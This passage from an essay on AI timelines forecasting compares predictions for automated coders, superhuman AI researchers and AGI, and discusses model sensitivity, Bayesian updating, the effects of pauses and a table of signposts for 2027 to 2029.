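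The August medians for the automated coder were about another six months earlier. The forecasters had also regraded their *AI 2027* scenario and estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65% at the start of the year. Kokotajlo gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's 10% date was June 2027, but his 90% date was October 2070. Their 90% dates were 40 years apart even though their medians differed by only about two years. A government deciding whether to prepare for a world without automated coders in 2040 would get very different answers from the two forecasters.

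The November revision came from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, three months later. The median moved later when they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, because this ruled out many runs with faster growth.

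Simpler methods gave later dates. Extrapolating research taste pointed to July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated pointed to late 2027, and the speed-ups staff reported pointed to mid-2028. The forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately slowed by a lot.

They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. This is a much higher standard than Kurzweil's educated human, so their forecast implies that AGI in his sense will probably arrive by 2029.

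The November revision partly reversed an earlier one. In December 2025 the forecasters had moved their date for the automated coder three to five years later than in their *AI 2027* model, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before fully automating it. If METR is right, that change in expectation was a mistake. The December revision came more from rebuilding the model than from new evidence about AI, so the more detailed model did not necessarily give a better date.

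### How far to trust the model

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa pointed out that the AI Futures model had 33 parameters and was extremely sensitive to the one that controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Reaching a one-year horizon takes nine doublings, and how long that takes depends heavily on whether the doubling time changes. At a steady four months each, the doublings take three years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about two years, and if each takes 10% longer, they take about four and a half.

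The forecasters expect doublings of the horizon to get easier because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so the trend line must eventually turn vertical. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the line will turn in the next few years. Epoch AI compared several curves by how well they predicted data held back from the fit. Two separate straight lines predicted best on three of its four metrics, including METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale. A single jump in the pace fits those data better than continuous acceleration does.

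Kwa built an eight-parameter model that doesn't use time horizons. If AI automates a fraction f of research tasks and people must do the rest, research goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. In his model, f approaches 100% but never reaches it. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model, chose its values by educated guesswork, and could not test it on earlier years because AI automated so little research before 2025. He published it nine months before METR's findings at Anthropic. The model is still a useful check because it predicts very advanced AI by the early 2030s without assuming that the doublings get easier. He thinks any reasonable model will predict a superhuman AI researcher before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

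By August the AI Futures forecasters had listed "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, including that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Their model still doesn't treat data shortages separately or include AI's help in designing and making chips. Until August it also left out the time it takes to train a new model after researchers find a better algorithm. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

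thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He also argues that anyone who made a large change because of METR's report had neglected earlier evidence, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. This is partly fair. But companies have commercial reasons to advertise fast progress, so it was sensible to give more weight to confirmation from outside.

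Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people raising the alarm as a small community whose premises many others dispute, and quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". If ten of them shorten their timelines after reading the same redacted report, their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent judgments would be.

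### Other current dates

| Forecaster | Date | Target | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | Weakly general AI | None |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | AGI, by a demanding standard | Researchers must still solve continuous learning, memory and uneven reasoning |
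| Kurzweil, April 2026 | By 2029 | AGI, as any cognitive task an educated human can do | None |
| Marcus, 2024 | Not by 2029 | AGI | None |
| METR, Kwa's model, February 2026 | 2032 | 99% automation of AI research | No wall and no deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | First general AI system, including a robot assembly task | None |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About the mid-2030s | AGI | None stated |
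| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | 2050 | The same | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The institute's 2050 date is easy to misread because it assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 under that assumption, the overall chance by that year is only about 40%.

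Differences in definition cannot explain the gap between the institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would also meet the institute's standard, or come very close to it. The AI Futures forecasters gave such AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, whereas half of the institute's experts put AGI in 2050 or later, even assuming it arrives this century. The panel answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report, so a new survey might narrow the gap, but the panel's answers would have to change a great deal to close it.

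In 2026, forecasts moved to earlier dates mainly because new models beat expectations. Tom's Guide attributes Hassabis's growing confidence partly to progress with agents. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author was surprised by Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, and then again by Opus 4.6. One strong model could have been ordinary variation, but several in a row suggested that the author's expected rate of progress was too low. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and computing models have all moved towards earlier dates, and consider this stronger evidence than a shift in any one of them. However, the methods are not fully independent, because the people behind each one saw the same new models.

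Forecasters had moved the other way in 2025. After GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2028, because he had thought unusually fast progress was quite possible and it had not happened. He also saw a reasonable case that the same results should raise the probability of full automation by 2033, since a steady trend was easier to trust, but he didn't think this outweighed the case for later dates. A single result can therefore make a very early date less likely and a fairly early one more likely, and reporting only a median can hide this.

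Sceptics usually give more weight to missing abilities than to trends. Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that AI companies pay experts to teach models particular skills, such as using Excel, which would waste money if models were about to learn on the job as people do. He also found it implausible that an automated researcher without human-like learning could invent it.

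The spending is good evidence that companies didn't expect to solve on-the-job learning immediately, but it doesn't show that the solution is many years away. As Dwarkesh acknowledged, teaching a common skill once can also be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. His argument about the automated researcher is less convincing, because people have often built machines with abilities they lack themselves. Kokotajlo also considers continual learning one of the two most plausible limits of current methods, but thinks a human-level version could be only a few years away.

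### Updating the probabilities

Bayes' theorem is a rule for how much a new result should change a forecast. A forecaster lists the possibilities, gives each a probability, and estimates how likely the result would be if each were true. The forecaster then multiplies the two numbers for each possibility and scales the products to add up to 100%, which gives the new probabilities.

Suppose the possibilities are fast, on-trend and slow progress, and the result is that outside testers confirm by the end of 2027 that a model keeps a new skill from one session to the next. The numbers here are illustrative.

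| Progress | Starting probability | Chance of the result | Product | New probability | AGI by end of 2029 | AGI by end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 0.6 | 0.150 | 46% | 60% | 90% |
| On-trend | 50% | 0.3 | 0.150 | 46% | 20% | 60% |
| Slow | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 8% | 3% | 20% |

The last two columns give the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and by the end of 2034 under each scenario. Before the result, the chance by the end of 2029 is 26%, the average of 60%, 20% and 3% weighted by the starting probabilities. With the new probabilities, it rises to 37%, and the chance by the end of 2034 rises from 58% to 71%. If 2027 ends without the result, the probabilities of the three scenarios become 15%, 52% and 33%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 falls to about 20%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a success has to lower it after a failure, though not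 necessarily by the same amount.

Counting the same evidence twice can badly distort a forecast. If the same model succeeded on a second test and the forecaster treated that result as independent, they would raise the probability of fast progress again, from 46% to 65%. But the second success may have been almost certain after the first, in which case the probability should barely change.

The same calculation shows the danger in how the AI Futures forecasters used METR's estimate. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. By keeping only the runs that matched the estimate, they treated it as certainly correct within the model. If METR instead had a 60% chance of reporting such a figure when it was true and a 10% chance when the real figure was much lower, its report would raise the probability of that acceleration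 from 4% to 20%. The 60% and 10% are invented, and other evidence of acceleration would raise the result. But the forecasters' February 2027 median applies only if METR is right.

### Pauses and shelved releases

Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its documentation implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Metaculus's dates allow for every kind of delay. If governments halted the training of advanced models for three years, the Metaculus dates should move later, but a forecast of what is technically feasible need not change.

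A forecaster can combine the cases with and without a slowdown. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by a certain year without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%, or 31%. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts like these because officials can see how their decisions would change the outcome.

Shelving the release of a trained model delays when outsiders can measure its capabilities but, unlike pausing training, doesn't delay the capabilities themselves. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. On a chart of public models, this would look like slower progress, even though OpenAI already had the model.

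A pause in training delays the next model, but often by less than the length of the pause. If researchers keep improving algorithms at half their usual pace during a six-month pause, they will have made three months' worth of algorithmic progress by the time training resumes.

Outsiders could follow the technology better if companies published measurements of unreleased models. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has shown how its models' perplexity after pretraining has improved over time, and has proposed this as a measure for pacing the industry. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. But it would miss progress from reinforcement learning, because a model can become much better at research without predicting ordinary text any better.

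Kurzweil put no condition on his date. If a treaty prevented AGI from arriving before 2030, his prediction would be wrong, but this would not show that he had misjudged the technology.

### Signposts for 2027 to 2029

Writing down thresholds before seeing the results can make forecasters less tempted to reinterpret them. The thresholds below are illustrative. For METR's time horizon, "faster" means a doubling time under three months and "slower" means one over six months. The OpenAI thresholds use the same doubling times and METR's success curve, with the steepness of 0.6 calculated earlier. The 50% threshold for Anthropic's automation index comes from Sarma and colleagues' advice to governments.

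The time horizon, the capabilities index and OpenAI's task results all depend heavily on software work, so a forecaster should not treat them as independent evidence. Where the table gives a yearly rate, the same thresholds apply in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

| Measure | Present value | Faster | Slower | The reading is invalid if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | About 40 hours in September 2026 | Over 1,400 hours by the end of 2027 | Under 240 hours at the end of 2027 | METR changes the tasks without testing enough models on both versions, or the result depends on how it counts cheating |
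| Epoch Capabilities Index | 167 in September 2026, rising about 15 points a year | A rise of more than 20 points in a year | A rise of less than 10 points in a year | Most of the benchmarks are saturated, or companies hold back their best models |
| OpenAI agents' success on tasks of two to four hours | 46% in October 2026 | Over 85% by the end of 2027 | Under 70% at the end of 2027 | Researchers start giving agents easier or harder tasks of the same length |
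| AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic | About 1.7 in October 2026, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.4 | At least 3 by the end of 2027 | Under 1.5 at the end of 2027 | No second group can see the evidence, or the gain comes from catching up with rivals |
| Anthropic's automation index | 26% in August 2026 | Over 80% by the end of 2027 | Under 50% at the end of 2027 | Anthropic changes what "leads" means, or many trivial experiments inflate the share |
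| Long-term memory storage in the AGI score | 0 out of 10 for GPT-5 in 2025 | At least 5 by the end of 2027 | Still 0 at the end of 2028 | The model passes by looking up notes, or the test has no break between sessions |
| New research projects that the original authors accept | 0 of 2 in July 2026 | At least 5 of 20 by the end of 2027 | Fewer than 2 of 20 at the end of 2028 | The answers were in the training data, or the testers chose the projects after seeing the results |
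| A secret test of 200 graduate-level tasks, at a graduate's price | Nobody has run one | At least 95% by the end of 2028 | Under 95% at the end of 2029 | The tasks leak, people help the system, or a pause stops companies from entering their best models |
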